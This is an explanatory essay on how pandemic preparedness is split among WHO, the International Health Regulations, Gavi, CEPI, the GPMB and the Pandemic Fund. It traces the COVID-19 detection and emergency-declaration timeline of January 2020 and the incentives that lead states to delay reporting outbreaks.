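# How pandemic preparedness was divided among global bodies, how the division performed, and what it implies for AI emergencies

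## The bodies that share pandemic preparedness

Pandemic preparedness means noticing dangerous outbreaks of infectious disease early, containing them where possible, and having vaccines, staff and money ready where containment fails. Most of this work happens inside countries, in clinics, laboratories and health ministries. The United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), a July draft of a declaration on pandemic prevention, preparedness and response (PPPR), says that states "bear the primary responsibility for the health and well-being of their peoples". The General Assembly adopted the declaration in October 2026 by 153 votes to three, with two abstentions, according to *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration But Say*, a statement by the advocacy coalition Friends of the High-Level Meeting on PPPR.

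Because outbreaks cross borders, states have built up international bodies in addition to their own ministries. None of these bodies is in charge of the others.

The layer has seven functions. Detection is learning that an unusual outbreak exists, and alarm is the formal declaration that it threatens other countries. Field response sends doctors, epidemiologists and supplies to where the patients are. Development turns laboratory candidates into vaccines, tests and treatments that regulators will accept. Purchasing buys those products and delivers them to countries, including countries that cannot pay for them. Financing provides the money for this work. Monitoring checks whether states and the international bodies are ready.

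The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, is responsible for detecting outbreaks, raising the alarm and responding in the field, where it works alongside governments and relief organisations. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), a set of binding rules among states, it collects reports of outbreaks and its Director-General can declare an international emergency. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays for vaccine development. Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, pays for vaccines in lower-income countries, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, usually handles the purchasing. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) reports on the world's readiness.

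Preparedness finance pays for laboratories, staff and surveillance before an outbreak, while surge finance is released once an outbreak has begun. The Pandemic Fund, a trust fund at the World Bank, was set up to provide preparedness finance. No body has surge finance as its main job, though WHO, the World Bank and others each keep some.

### How the division arose

Nobody designed this arrangement as a whole. When states founded WHO in 1948 they meant it to lead, and the title survives: the founders of the Pandemic Fund, writing in 2022, still called WHO "the directing and coordinating authority for health within the United Nations system". Its members are governments, each with one vote in the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting that sets its policy and budget. In 2005 the Assembly rewrote the IHR, two years after SARS, a new coronavirus that China's government had been slow to report.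 The old rules had covered a short list of named diseases. The revised ones oblige states to notify WHO of any event that might become an international emergency, whatever its cause. A further set of amendments took effect in September 2025, as the Independent Panel's *A World Safer from Pandemic Threats* (2026) records. (The panel, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reported to the Assembly on COVID-19 in 2021 and has kept going since.)

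Gavi, founded in 2000, had little to do with pandemics at first. *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (Klabbers, 2025) traces it to a summit that the World Bank convened in March 1998, when childhood immunisation in the poorest countries had stalled. Newer vaccines existed, but those countries could not afford most of them. At the summit, a drug industry representative asked why companies should spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an AIDS vaccine for poor countries when nobody was buying the existing vaccines for them. The participants concluded that repairing the market required getting those unused vaccines bought. Gavi later took on outbreak work as well. It now funds global stockpiles of vaccines against Ebola, cholera, meningococcal disease and yellow fever, and it helped run COVAX, which pooled vaccine purchases during the COVID-19 pandemic.

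The three newest bodies were each created after a failure. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, an experimental vaccine existed, but nobody had paid to test it in people. Donors founded CEPI in 2017 to finance such work in advance. WHO and the World Bank set up the GPMB in 2018 in response to the same epidemic. COVID-19 led the G20, the group of large economies, to ask the World Bank for the Pandemic Fund, as Devex's *How a new pandemic preparedness fund at the World Bank could work* reported. The Bank's directors approved it on 30 June 2022.

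### Why founders did not enlarge WHO

WHO could in principle have received all this money and all these tasks, but it did not, partly because of how it is funded. States' fixed dues cover a minority of its budget, and donors tie much of the rest to programmes they choose. A donor that already attaches conditions to its gifts loses little by giving to a separate fund instead, and may gain a seat on that fund's board.

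Those seats mattered most to funders who are not states. Foundations and vaccine companies have no vote in the World Health Assembly, but both had seats on Gavi's board from its first formal meeting in October 1999, a month before the Gates Foundation signed a five-year grant of $750 million. According to Klabbers, Bill and Melinda Gates wanted measurable results and did not want their money to replace government funding. Today the board has 18 seats for institutions and constituencies, nine for independent individuals, and a non-voting seat for the chief executive. Donor and recipient governments hold five seats each, vaccine manufacturers two, and WHO one.

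CEPI's funders have a stronger position. Under CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2025), four of the twelve voting board members represent investors, and the board elects the other eight. A council of funders must first approve any single commitment above $100 million. WHO's representative may attend and speak at board meetings but has no vote, and the board can exclude non-voting members from confidential sessions.

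A World Bank paper on the planned Pandemic Fund proposed giving votes to the founding donors and only observer status to WHO, according to Transparency International Global Health's *A Scoping Review of Governance Challenges in International Health* (2022). Critics objected that donors would dominate, and the founders changed the plan. The Pandemic Fund's *Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response Governance Framework* (2022) allots nine seats to contributing governments, nine to governments that may receive grants, two to civil society and one to foundations. If the board can't reach consensus, a proposal needs two thirds of the votes on the contributors' side and two thirds on the side of recipients and civil society. When all members are present, four votes on either side can block it. WHO remained an observer, though one of its senior officials chairs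 the panel of experts that assesses proposals.

CEPI was also attractive because it could act quickly. Its twelve voting members meet every quarter, while the World Health Assembly brings together more than 190 delegations once a year. In an international emergency, CEPI's chair can call the members to a teleconference with less than the usual ten business days' notice.

The influence of distrust in WHO is harder to document than the allocation of seats, though WHO's slow response to Ebola in West Africa had clearly damaged its standing with donors. A separate monitor also made sense regardless of anyone's opinion of WHO. KFF's *WHO, World Bank Launch Global Preparedness Monitoring Board* lists UN agencies among those whose readiness the new board was to check, and WHO, as a UN agency, could hardly assess itself impartially. But the founders made the board only partly independent. WHO's Director-General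 and the World Bank's President appoint its members, and WHO supplies its secretariat. GPMB conceded in its strategic plan for 2021–2023, *A World Prepared*, that these ties affected its real or perceived independence.

The Pandemic Fund's founders argued that preparedness loses out to more urgent needs in a general health budget, because its benefits come years later and may never be visible. A fund that can spend only on preparedness removes that competition, at least for the money it holds. Funders' desire for control is therefore not the whole explanation for the fund. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that low- and middle-income countries needed an extra $31 billion a year for preparedness, about two thirds of it from their own budgets and $10.5 billion from outside. By September 2022, donors had promised the fund a little over $1.4 billion in total.

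### What each body is in law, and what it can compel

The founders also chose different legal forms. Gavi is a Swiss foundation with privileges resembling those of an international organisation. Gavi's *Governance and legal structures* explains that Gavi is also the sole member of a British company, the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), which borrows on the capital markets for Gavi's programmes. CEPI is a Norwegian association that describes itself as mainly a giver of grants where market incentives fail (CEPI, 2025). The Pandemic Fund has its own board but relies on the World Bank as trustee and secretariat.

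| Body | Function | Legal basis | Who governs it | Where its money comes from | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO (1948) | Detection, alarm, field response | Treaty among states; UN specialised agency | Member states, one vote each | States' dues and larger voluntary gifts, many of them earmarked | Very little: its teams need a government's consent to enter a country |
| IHR (revised 2005) | Rules for detection and alarm | Regulations binding on states that do not opt out | The states that are party to them; WHO administers them | No fund of their own; states pay for compliance | States must notify WHO of possible emergencies, but face no penalty for silence |
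| Gavi (2000) | Purchasing | Swiss foundation | 27 voting members: 18 representatives, 9 independents | Governments, the Gates Foundation, other private donors, borrowing through IFFIm | The terms of its own grants and contracts |
| CEPI (2017) | Development | Norwegian non-profit association | 12 voting members: 4 for investors, 8 independents | Over 30 governments, the European Commission, foundations | The terms of its own grants |
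| GPMB (2018) | Monitoring | Convened by WHO and the World Bank | Political leaders and experts whom the two conveners appoint | Germany, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome, Resolve to Save Lives | Nothing |
| The Pandemic Fund (2022) | Preparedness finance | Trust fund at the World Bank | 21 voting members: 10 for contributors, 9 for recipient governments, 2 for civil society | Voluntary gifts from governments and foundations | The terms of its own grants |

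As the last column shows, these bodies have little power to compel anyone. Only the IHR bind states as such, and even under them a government that hides an outbreak risks little more than embarrassment. Gavi, CEPI and the Pandemic Fund have some leverage over the poorer countries, laboratories and manufacturers they fund, but almost none over a rich state that closes its borders or buys up the vaccine supply. The GPMB describes its own leverage as "moral authority, rather than formal authority". Merging all six would not create any power to compel that they lack now.

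### Regime complexes and hand-offs

Political scientists call this kind of arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping international bodies and rules on one subject with no hierarchy among them. WHO, for example, has one of 27 votes at Gavi, a non-voting seat at CEPI and observer status at the Pandemic Fund, and it runs the GPMB's secretariat, but it cannot give orders to any of these bodies.

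Much in such a system depends on hand-offs, the points at which one body must act on what another has produced. For example, one body may have to investigate signs of an outbreak that another detected, or order doses of a vaccine that another approved.

Gavi's partners once divided a vaccine program among several organizations, and the hand-offs between them worked. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to bring a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia, to poor countries sooner. WHO judged whether each product met the standard. UNICEF signed ten-year contracts with the manufacturers, who promised to charge no more than $3.50 a dose and received another $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of their doses. The World Bank held the donors' money and guaranteed their pledges on its own balance sheet. Klabbers calls the scheme an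 excellent template, if a legally cumbersome one. But its designers had from 2006 to 2008 to write every hand-off into a contract before the first delivery, which is more time than an outbreak allows.

### What a division of functions can be expected to do

The first argument for dividing the work is that a body with one job can hire experts in it and write its rules to suit it. UNICEF knew how to run a tender, but its financial rules barred it from signing a long-term purchase guarantee unless it already had the cash. Gavi could give manufacturers such a guarantee directly. In 2013 the two combined these powers, and an Indian manufacturer agreed to supply a five-in-one childhood vaccine at $1.19 a dose, compared with an average of $2.17 the year before.

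New bodies can also draw new money. The Gates Foundation pledged $750 million to Gavi in 1999, and its commitments had reached $4.1 billion by June 2022. It probably would not have given WHO $750 million in 1999. But a new fund may divert money from older ones instead of adding to the total. Transparency International Global Health's *Why the World Bank’s Pandemic Fund Must Get Governance and Accountability Right* raised this risk when the Pandemic Fund was new.

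Dividing the work among several bodies also adds some resilience, because the others can carry on if one runs into trouble or loses a donor, but shared funders limit this benefit. The Gates Foundation funds Gavi, CEPI, the GPMB and the Pandemic Fund, and Wellcome, a British foundation, funds all of these except Gavi. If a few funders changed their priorities, it would affect most of the system at once. Some functions also have no backup. The GPMB's mandate ends in 2026, and Health Policy Watch, a news site, warns that nothing may replace it.

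Dividing the work risks gaps, where each body assumes that a task belongs to another, and duplication, where several do the same one. The Independent Panel found both in monitoring, with too many frameworks for judging countries' preparedness and major gaps in knowledge about financing or operational readiness. One academic told the panel, "Everybody is measuring something. But it seems like nobody really owns anything." The Pandemic Fund's founders saw that their own project could add to the problem, and wrote into its principles that it should integrate existing efforts and avoid becoming another silo.

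However, resilience requires some duplication. If reformers remove every overlap, there will be no second body able to take over when one fails.

The remaining drawback is that the bodies can disagree over who leads. Even in the successful vaccine deals, the partners needed time to settle their roles. UNICEF, the longstanding buyer, might well have expected to shape the market, but Gavi came to do much of that work. Such a disagreement adds some months of negotiation for routine vaccines, and a delay of that length could determine how far an epidemic spreads if it doubles every few weeks.

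Not every failure in a divided system comes from the division. If a government refuses entry to investigators, or rich states buy the first year's vaccine for themselves, a single global health agency with the same members and powers would have faced the same problem. The division is to blame when two bodies did what their mandates required and the work still stopped at the hand-off between them, or when they spent the decisive weeks settling whose job it was.

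## Detecting outbreaks

On 27 December 2019 Zhang Jixian, head of respiratory medicine at a hospital in Wuhan, China, told her superiors that three members of one family had pneumonia of unknown cause. She thought it unlikely that three relatives would fall ill together unless the disease was infectious. Her hospital informed the district's disease control centre, and city experts began to investigate two days later. On 31 December the city's health commission alerted the national authorities in Beijing. *COVID-19 and China* (Lawrence, 2020), a chronology for the US Congress, traces the report through these offices.

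The national government should then have notified WHO, as it is required to do. WHO instead learned of this outbreak through event-based surveillance, which means monitoring news stories, clinicians' posts and rumours.

### The official route

Every state must name an office to deal with WHO, its National IHR Focal Point, as Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026) records. Article 6 of the International Health Regulations then requires the state to assess unusual events with a decision tree, Annex 2, which asks four questions:

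- Is the event's impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* lists four diseases that require notification in all circumstances: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS.

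By 31 December, Wuhan's officials knew of 27 cases of unknown cause, seven of them serious. That alone seems enough to answer yes to the first two questions. A commercial laboratory had also reported SARS in one patient, though this later proved wrong.

The 24 hours run from the assessment, not from the first patient. National authorities first have 48 hours to assess urgent reports, according to WHO slides published by PAHO (2023), WHO's office for the Americas. A state can therefore take about three days after a report reaches the capital and still comply. The rules set no number of hours for a report to get from the hospital to the capital. India, New Zealand and the United States were among the governments that proposed adding a 48-hour limit on assessment to Article 6, according to a WHO compilation (2023). States left it out of the amendments they adopted in 2024, reproduced by the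 Council of the European Union.

The decision to notify WHO may also need approval from higher up in the government. In Britain the focal point seeks sign-off from the health ministry before it notifies WHO of a confirmed case of a disease on the always-notify list, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. If experts strongly suspect such a disease but lack laboratory confirmation, the focal point may discuss it with WHO but does not have to.

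A government that notifies WHO also risks losing trade and tourists within days. Article 43 is supposed to limit the damage. Other states should choose the least restrictive measure that protects health equally well, and must give WHO their reasons within 48 hours if they seriously disrupt traffic. But a state that ignores Article 43 faces no greater penalty than one that hides an outbreak. Timely reporting therefore depends on willingness to report as well as the capacity to detect. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* draws this distinction.

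China has reported other outbreaks both faster and more slowly than it reported COVID-19 in Wuhan. It told its public about SARS 87 days after the first identified case and about COVID-19 after roughly 23, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. A Shanghai hospital reported the first case of H7N9 bird flu in 2013 after six days, compared with 20 for the first COVID-19 case in Wuhan, according to *Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses*. The 20-day figure is rough because the researchers assumed that the first known patient was already in hospital when the illness began. Even 10 days would be far longer than the period the treaty regulates.

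### Influenza samples and the bargain over them

States have shared a laboratory network for influenza since 1952, now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS). Clinics swab patients with flu-like illness and send the samples to a national influenza centre, which more than 120 countries have. The national centre identifies the viruses and forwards representative and unusual ones to a few WHO collaborating centres, which sequence them and test whether antibodies against the current vaccine strains still recognise them.

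WHO convenes experts from the network twice a year to recommend strains for the next seasonal vaccine, in February for the northern hemisphere and in September for the southern. Laboratories then prepare versions of the chosen viruses that manufacturers can grow, and production takes about six months. This hand-off works every year, probably because manufacturers are waiting for the result and everyone knows the date, neither of which is true for an unknown coronavirus.

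The network depended on countries sharing virus samples for free. Around the start of 2007 Indonesia, which had one of the highest human death tolls from H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending them. Its government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus, and Indonesians could expect to get such a vaccine late and at a high price, if at all.

After four years of negotiation, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework in 2011. States agreed to promptly share influenza viruses with pandemic potential. In return, vaccine manufacturers that receive the viruses sign contracts with WHO, typically promising to provide about a tenth of their pandemic vaccine output free or at an affordable price. The industry also pays a yearly contribution equal to half the running costs of WHO's influenza surveillance network. No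 influenza pandemic has yet tested these contracts.

The framework does not cover coronaviruses or seasonal flu. Negotiators now want to extend the bargain to other pathogens through an annex to the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty the Assembly adopted in 2025.

### The unofficial route

Article 9 of the IHR lets WHO consider reports from sources other than governments, and WHO must then try to verify them with the state concerned. Article 10 gives that state 24 hours to reply. If the state declines WHO's offer to collaborate, WHO can share what it knows with other governments when the risk is serious enough.

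One of the main sources of outbreak reports is ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, which began as an email list in 1994. Its contributors send in local news, official notices and first-hand reports, and specialist moderators check them, add context and post them. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the site has no graphics so that people with poor connections can use it. In *Beyond early warning*, McKnight, Aboushady and Lane (2024) counted 29,933 ProMED posts from 2010 to 2019.

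Informal networks can also check a rumour. In October 2020 local media in South Sudan reported three sudden deaths with bleeding, which raised fears of Ebola. Health professionals who answer queries for the EpiCore network confirmed the deaths and reported that three living patients with similar symptoms had tested negative for Ebola and other haemorrhagic fevers. *Using EpiCore to Enable Rapid Verification of Potential Health Threats* cites the case as an example of how quickly such queries can ease fears. But nobody had taken samples from the dead, so the cause of those deaths remained unknown.

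WHO's own tool is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), software that collects public reports, including ProMED's, and sorts them for analysts at WHO and in governments. WHO's Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence, which opened in Berlin in 2021 with German funding, now leads the development of EIOS. Better software can find more signals, but people still have to choose which ones to pass on. In an average month, according to the slides PAHO published, WHO detected about 1,000 relevant signals, and analysts highlighted 40 of them for its emergency programme. These led to 35 new events, ten notices to national focal points and five rapid risk assessments.

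Members of the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which WHO and its partners created in 2000, exchange alerts and lend experts to countries that ask for help. WHO's log of the COVID-19 response (WHO, 2020) lists public health agencies, laboratories, UN agencies and relief organisations among the members. Alerts can go out within hours, but experts cannot leave until the host government has agreed to receive them.

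### From the first notices to the genome

The table combines Lawrence's chronology with WHO's log. Clock times are Wuhan's.

| Date | What happened | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission orders hospitals to report pneumonia of unknown cause. Doctors share the mistaken SARS result. | Internal notices, which someone leaks online within minutes; private chat groups |
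| 31 December | Yicai, a financial news outlet, reports the outbreak at 10:16 a.m. ProMED posts a translation at 12:59 p.m. The commission announces 27 cases at 1:38 p.m. | News site; ProMED; the commission's website |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the outbreak. | Formal request under the IHR |
| 2 January | WHO repeats its request and tells GOARN's partners. The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequences the genome. | Letter to the National Health Commission; GOARN; no release of the genome |
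| 3 January | Chinese officials give WHO information. The head of China's disease control agency tells his US counterpart about the outbreak. | Official reply to WHO; telephone |
| 4 January | WHO tells the public about the cluster. | Twitter |
| 5 January | WHO sends details to all governments. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai sequences the genome. | IHR Event Information System and a public bulletin; deposit in GenBank, a US database, without release |
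| 6 January | The US disease control agency advises travellers to Wuhan to take precautions. | Public travel notice |
| 7 January | China's disease control agency sequences the genome, by the official Chinese account. | No release |
| 8 January | *The Wall Street Journal* reports a new coronavirus. | Newspaper |
| 9 January | Chinese state media, then WHO, announce the new coronavirus. | News media; WHO statement |
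| 10 January | China shares materials for a diagnostic test with WHO, by its own account. | Government to WHO |
| 11 January | The Fudan team releases the genome at 9:08 a.m. Three other Chinese teams follow. WHO receives sequences from the government. | Virological.org, an open research site; GISAID, a platform for influenza data; government to WHO |

Accounts differ on who at WHO saw the news first. A WHO official told reporters in April 2020 that headquarters had learned of the outbreak from ProMED. In its later log, WHO says its China office found the city's statement online and EIOS also picked up the ProMED post. China's government did not bring the news to WHO in either account. Lawrence concludes that China may not have notified WHO on its own initiative, although Article 6 required it to. WHO obscured the matter on 5 January by writing that its China office "was informed" of the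 cases, without saying by whom.

Verification took about two days from the formal request, a minor delay even against the 24-hour limit in Article 10. Michael Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, described the limit as 24 to 48 hours. He also maintained that Chinese officials had contacted WHO immediately, the South China Morning Post reported.

The genome took longer to become public, and the first public sequence came nine days after the Wuhan institute's. On 3 January the National Health Commission had reportedly ordered laboratories not to publish anything about the disease. The day after the Fudan team released its sequence, the Shanghai authorities closed its laboratory for "rectification", though it is not clear whether the release was the reason. Documents that a US House committee released in 2024 show that a researcher in Beijing had submitted a nearly complete sequence to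 GenBank even earlier, on 28 December, but the entry lacked technical details and GenBank never published it.

### How much faster the unofficial route was

ProMED's post appeared 39 minutes before Wuhan's public statement and three days before China's government gave WHO any information. ProMED counts COVID-19 among the outbreaks it was first to report, but this is fair only if the Chinese press is excluded, because its post was a translation of a story by Yicai. Yicai had reported on notices written by city officials, which it confirmed by calling the health commission's public hotline. The unofficial route was faster than the government's formal notification, but it depended on what local officials already knew.

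*Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China* describes a search of public reports from October 2019 to February 2020 that found only two potentially relevant items from before 31 December. One concerned a serious unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan's province in November. The other, dated 26 December, mentioned a suspected new coronavirus in a single sample, and its link no longer works. The search found 11 reports of pneumonia in the last three months of 2019, compared with 12 in the same months of 2018, so counting news stories would not have revealed anything unusual. The evidence was in hospitals and sequencing companies, and outsiders did not have access to it.

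Defenders of the existing networks reply that the world had an early signal, and they are mostly right. McKnight and colleagues, who work for WHO, note that many countries received urgent warnings about COVID-19 and still adapted too slowly. They also looked for findings that changed how an outbreak was understood after its first alert. In Brazil's Zika epidemic, for example, 205 days passed between the first detection and formal notice of microcephaly, a birth defect that the virus causes.

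The decisive finding in Wuhan was that the virus passed from person to person. Zhang suspected this on 27 December. On 5 January the city's commission said it had no clear evidence of such transmission, and from 11 to 16 January it reported no new cases. On 14 January a WHO expert told reporters that limited transmission between people was certainly possible, while WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of it. China confirmed it on 20 January, 24 days after Zhang's report, when Lunar New Year travel was already under way. WHO's first mission reached Wuhan the same day.

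Faster confirmation would have helped only governments that were prepared to act on it. The Independent Panel found in *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) that most countries did not respond adequately even after WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The panel still wanted quicker verification and notification, and its interim report said the alert system seemed to come from an "earlier analogue era", according to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*. The panel's final report put most of the blame on WHO's member states, according to the same outlet's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*.

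These delays are hard to blame on the division of labour, because they occurred inside China, before and after the alert passed between global bodies. ProMED's post reached WHO on the day it appeared, and GOARN's partners heard two days later.

### Money and coverage since

The division helps explain why ProMED nearly collapsed. A charity, the International Society for Infectious Diseases (ISID), has hosted it since 1999, while WHO and governments use the reports. In August 2023, 21 of ProMED's 38 paid editors and moderators went on strike over what they saw as ISID's neglect, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023). ISID had run short of money and planned to charge ProMED's 20,000 subscribers. In *Statement on the Future of ProMED*, ISID's chief executive, MacKinnon, appealed for unrestricted grants to cover staff and software.

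ProMED survived and introduced a login and subscription tiers, which it announced in *Coming Soon*. In 2026 its team worked from more than 24 countries, but its parent organization, ISID, was still asking for support in *Sustaining Trusted Global Infectious Disease Networks*. Charging readers may keep the service running, but it could also discourage the clinicians in poor countries whose reports make it useful.

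The networks that WHO runs have a larger sponsor, but WHO itself is shrinking. In May 2025 states approved a WHO budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–2027, about a fifth less than WHO had first proposed. The United States' withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026. The US disease control agency's laboratory in Atlanta had long been one of the few collaborating centres at the core of GISRS, so WHO loses expertise and virus samples as well as dues.

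EIOS has meanwhile spread to more than 100 countries, but wider coverage does not guarantee that anyone acts on what it finds. *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (2026), a column on the 2026 Ebola epidemic, cites an analysis in which ProMED, EIOS and a similar service, HealthMap, had signals available and the problem was something other than a lack of signals.

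## Declaring an international health emergency

After WHO confirms an outbreak, its Director-General has to decide whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A PHEIC is a formal alert under the International Health Regulations, and it was the highest one until September 2025. No other body can declare a PHEIC, though Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, declared a separate continental emergency over mpox in 2024.

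### How the alarm works

The regulations define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases, deaths or countries, so applying it takes judgment.

Article 12 gives the decision to the Director-General, who consults others first. If he thinks an emergency is under way, he consults the government of the affected country, and the two have 48 hours to agree. He also convenes an Emergency Committee of experts, whom he picks for that outbreak, mainly from a standing roster. At least one should be nominated by the affected state. That state may put its case to the committee, but it cannot ask for a postponement to do so.

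The committee advises on whether the event is an emergency and what governments should do about it. The Director-General must consider that advice, information from the affected state, the four questions in Annex 2, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health, travel and trade. He alone makes the final decision. In July 2022 he declared mpox an emergency although the committee had failed to agree.

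A declaration comes with temporary recommendations. These can range from no special measures to screening, quarantine or refusing entry to people who may carry the disease. WHO must choose measures no more restrictive than protecting health requires. The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

A declaration gives WHO several duties but governments almost none. WHO must publish the decision, the committee's views and the recommendations. It can also share more of what governments tell it. Before a declaration, it must keep much of that information confidential unless one of a few exceptions applies, such as confirmed international spread. The regulations define the recommendations to governments as "non-binding advice". Governments must report outbreaks and explain any border closures whether or not there is a declaration, and the regulations provide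 no funding when one is made.

Ignoring the advice may still hurt a government politically. Ayelet Berman, a specialist in global health law at the National University of Singapore, told FactCheck.org that she expected international scrutiny and perhaps a backlash, but no legal consequence (*RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations*, 2025).

### The meetings of January 2020

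The Emergency Committee on the new coronavirus first met by teleconference on 22 January 2020, two days after China confirmed that the virus spread between people. After four and a half hours its members still disagreed, so they advised against a declaration and offered to meet again within days. The same day, Wuhan's authorities announced new containment measures, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the committee back for 23 January.

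At that second session, Chinese officials reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. The infection had spread through chains of four successive patients in Wuhan, and there were also cases in Japan, South Korea and Thailand. An early estimate put the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects when nobody is immune, between 1.4 and 2.5. An epidemic grows when this number is above 1. WHO (2020) recorded in its summary that several members still thought it was too early to declare a PHEIC because of its "restrictive and binary nature". The committee proposed meeting again in about ten days and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

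The outbreak appears to have met every part of the definition. The virus had crossed borders, and the committee was asking for an international mission and better coordination. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, in *COVID-19* (2021), judged that the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January. The word "restrictive" suggests that some members were considering the consequences of an alarm as well as the facts of the outbreak, though the summary does not explain what they meant by it.

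Tedros then travelled to China, and the committee met again on 30 January. By then China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020) counts 83 cases in 18 other countries, while the panel later gave 98. Only seven of the 83 patients had not been to China, but the virus had spread between people in three countries outside China. The committee now agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC, and Tedros declared it that day. The committee thought countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced contacts and kept people apart. It did not recommend restricting travel or trade.

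### How governments responded

The panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Only a minority of countries began a comprehensive response after the declaration, a handful of them before they had a confirmed case. Many others waited until March, when the virus was spreading locally or hospitals were filling up. The panel had already concluded in an interim report that any country with a likely case should have started containment immediately in January, according to UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021).

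On 11 March, with 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic. The word had no legal force, because the regulations did not then use or define it. Many people had apparently not understood that WHO had already issued its highest alert six weeks earlier. Many countries took concerted action after WHO used the word "pandemic", but by then the disease had also been spreading visibly for weeks, so nobody can say how much the word contributed.

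The panel gave two reasons for the inaction: governments did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences remained uncertain. Its review of 28 countries supports the idea that domestic readiness mattered more than the emergency declaration. Countries that SARS had hit hard in 2003 had since set up clear chains of command for outbreaks, and several of them acted early. However, the panel chose the 28 partly by their death rates, which makes it easier to find an explanation that fits the outcomes.

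In the summary of its report, the Independent Panel also criticised the formal procedures for notification and declaration as "much too slow". WHO had raised the possibility of spread between people but described the risk according to the evidence available at the time. The panel thought WHO could have told governments to assume that people were infecting each other until the evidence showed otherwise, and that it should do so for any new respiratory pathogen.

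Such a rule would have brought the warning forward by about two weeks in this case. It would also have produced a false alarm in 2013 over H7N9 bird flu, which never spread easily among people. Two weeks' notice of a pandemic may be worth a few false alarms, but governments that have acted on several may ignore the next warning.

Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, told Gulf News that the panel had failed to hold China's government accountable despite marked delays in reporting. Stronger criticism of China would still not explain how other governments responded in February, when all of them had already been warned.

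The division of labour among global bodies doesn't explain the lost month either. WHO alone had the power to declare the emergency, and it told every government. The hand-off from WHO to national governments failed, because governments had no legal duty to act on the declaration.

### The cost of eight days

Eight days passed between the committee's first meeting and the declaration. If infections double every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of about 6.4 days, an early estimate for Wuhan, the result is:

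2^(8/6.4) = 2^1.25 ≈ 2.4

For every 100 people infected by 22 January, there would be about 240 by 30 January. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Over the same delay, infections would grow more than sixfold if they doubled every three days, and about 1.7-fold if they doubled every ten.

Confirmed cases are a poor guide to how fast an outbreak is growing. China's count rose almost fourteenfold between 23 and 30 January, which would mean a doubling time of less than two days, but laboratories were probably catching up with infections from earlier weeks.

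The formula measures the harm from delay only if action against the virus also starts eight days later. China closed off Wuhan on 23 January, a week before the declaration and on the same day that the committee declined for the second time to advise one. Most other governments did little for weeks after the declaration. A government that acted in March because its hospitals were filling would probably have acted then whenever the emergency was declared.

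Over the 41 days between the declaration and 11 March, the same formula gives a multiplier of about 85. Real epidemics do not grow at a constant rate for that long, so the figure is only an illustration, but it suggests that the delay after the declaration did far more harm than the delay before it. An earlier declaration might still have helped the minority of governments that responded to it, as well as laboratories and funders that were ready to start work.

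### Why a state may prefer silence

A government that reports an outbreak early can expect help, but also travel and trade restrictions from other countries. A calculation with invented numbers shows how not reporting can look like the better choice.

Suppose officials see a 10% chance that a cluster of cases will become a large epidemic. If it does, early foreign help would save the country $2 billion, so the expected gain from reporting is $200 million. Reporting also carries an 80% chance of restrictions that would cost $500 million, an expected loss of $400 million. On average, then, reporting leaves the country $200 million worse off. It would break even only if the chance of a large epidemic rose to 20%, and foreign help becomes less valuable while the government waits for evidence that it has.

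This calculation ignores the benefit to other countries. If early warning would save them $10 billion in a large epidemic, it is worth $1 billion to them on average. The world therefore gains $800 million from a report that costs the reporting state $200 million. The other countries could compensate that state and still gain, but no arrangement exists for doing so.

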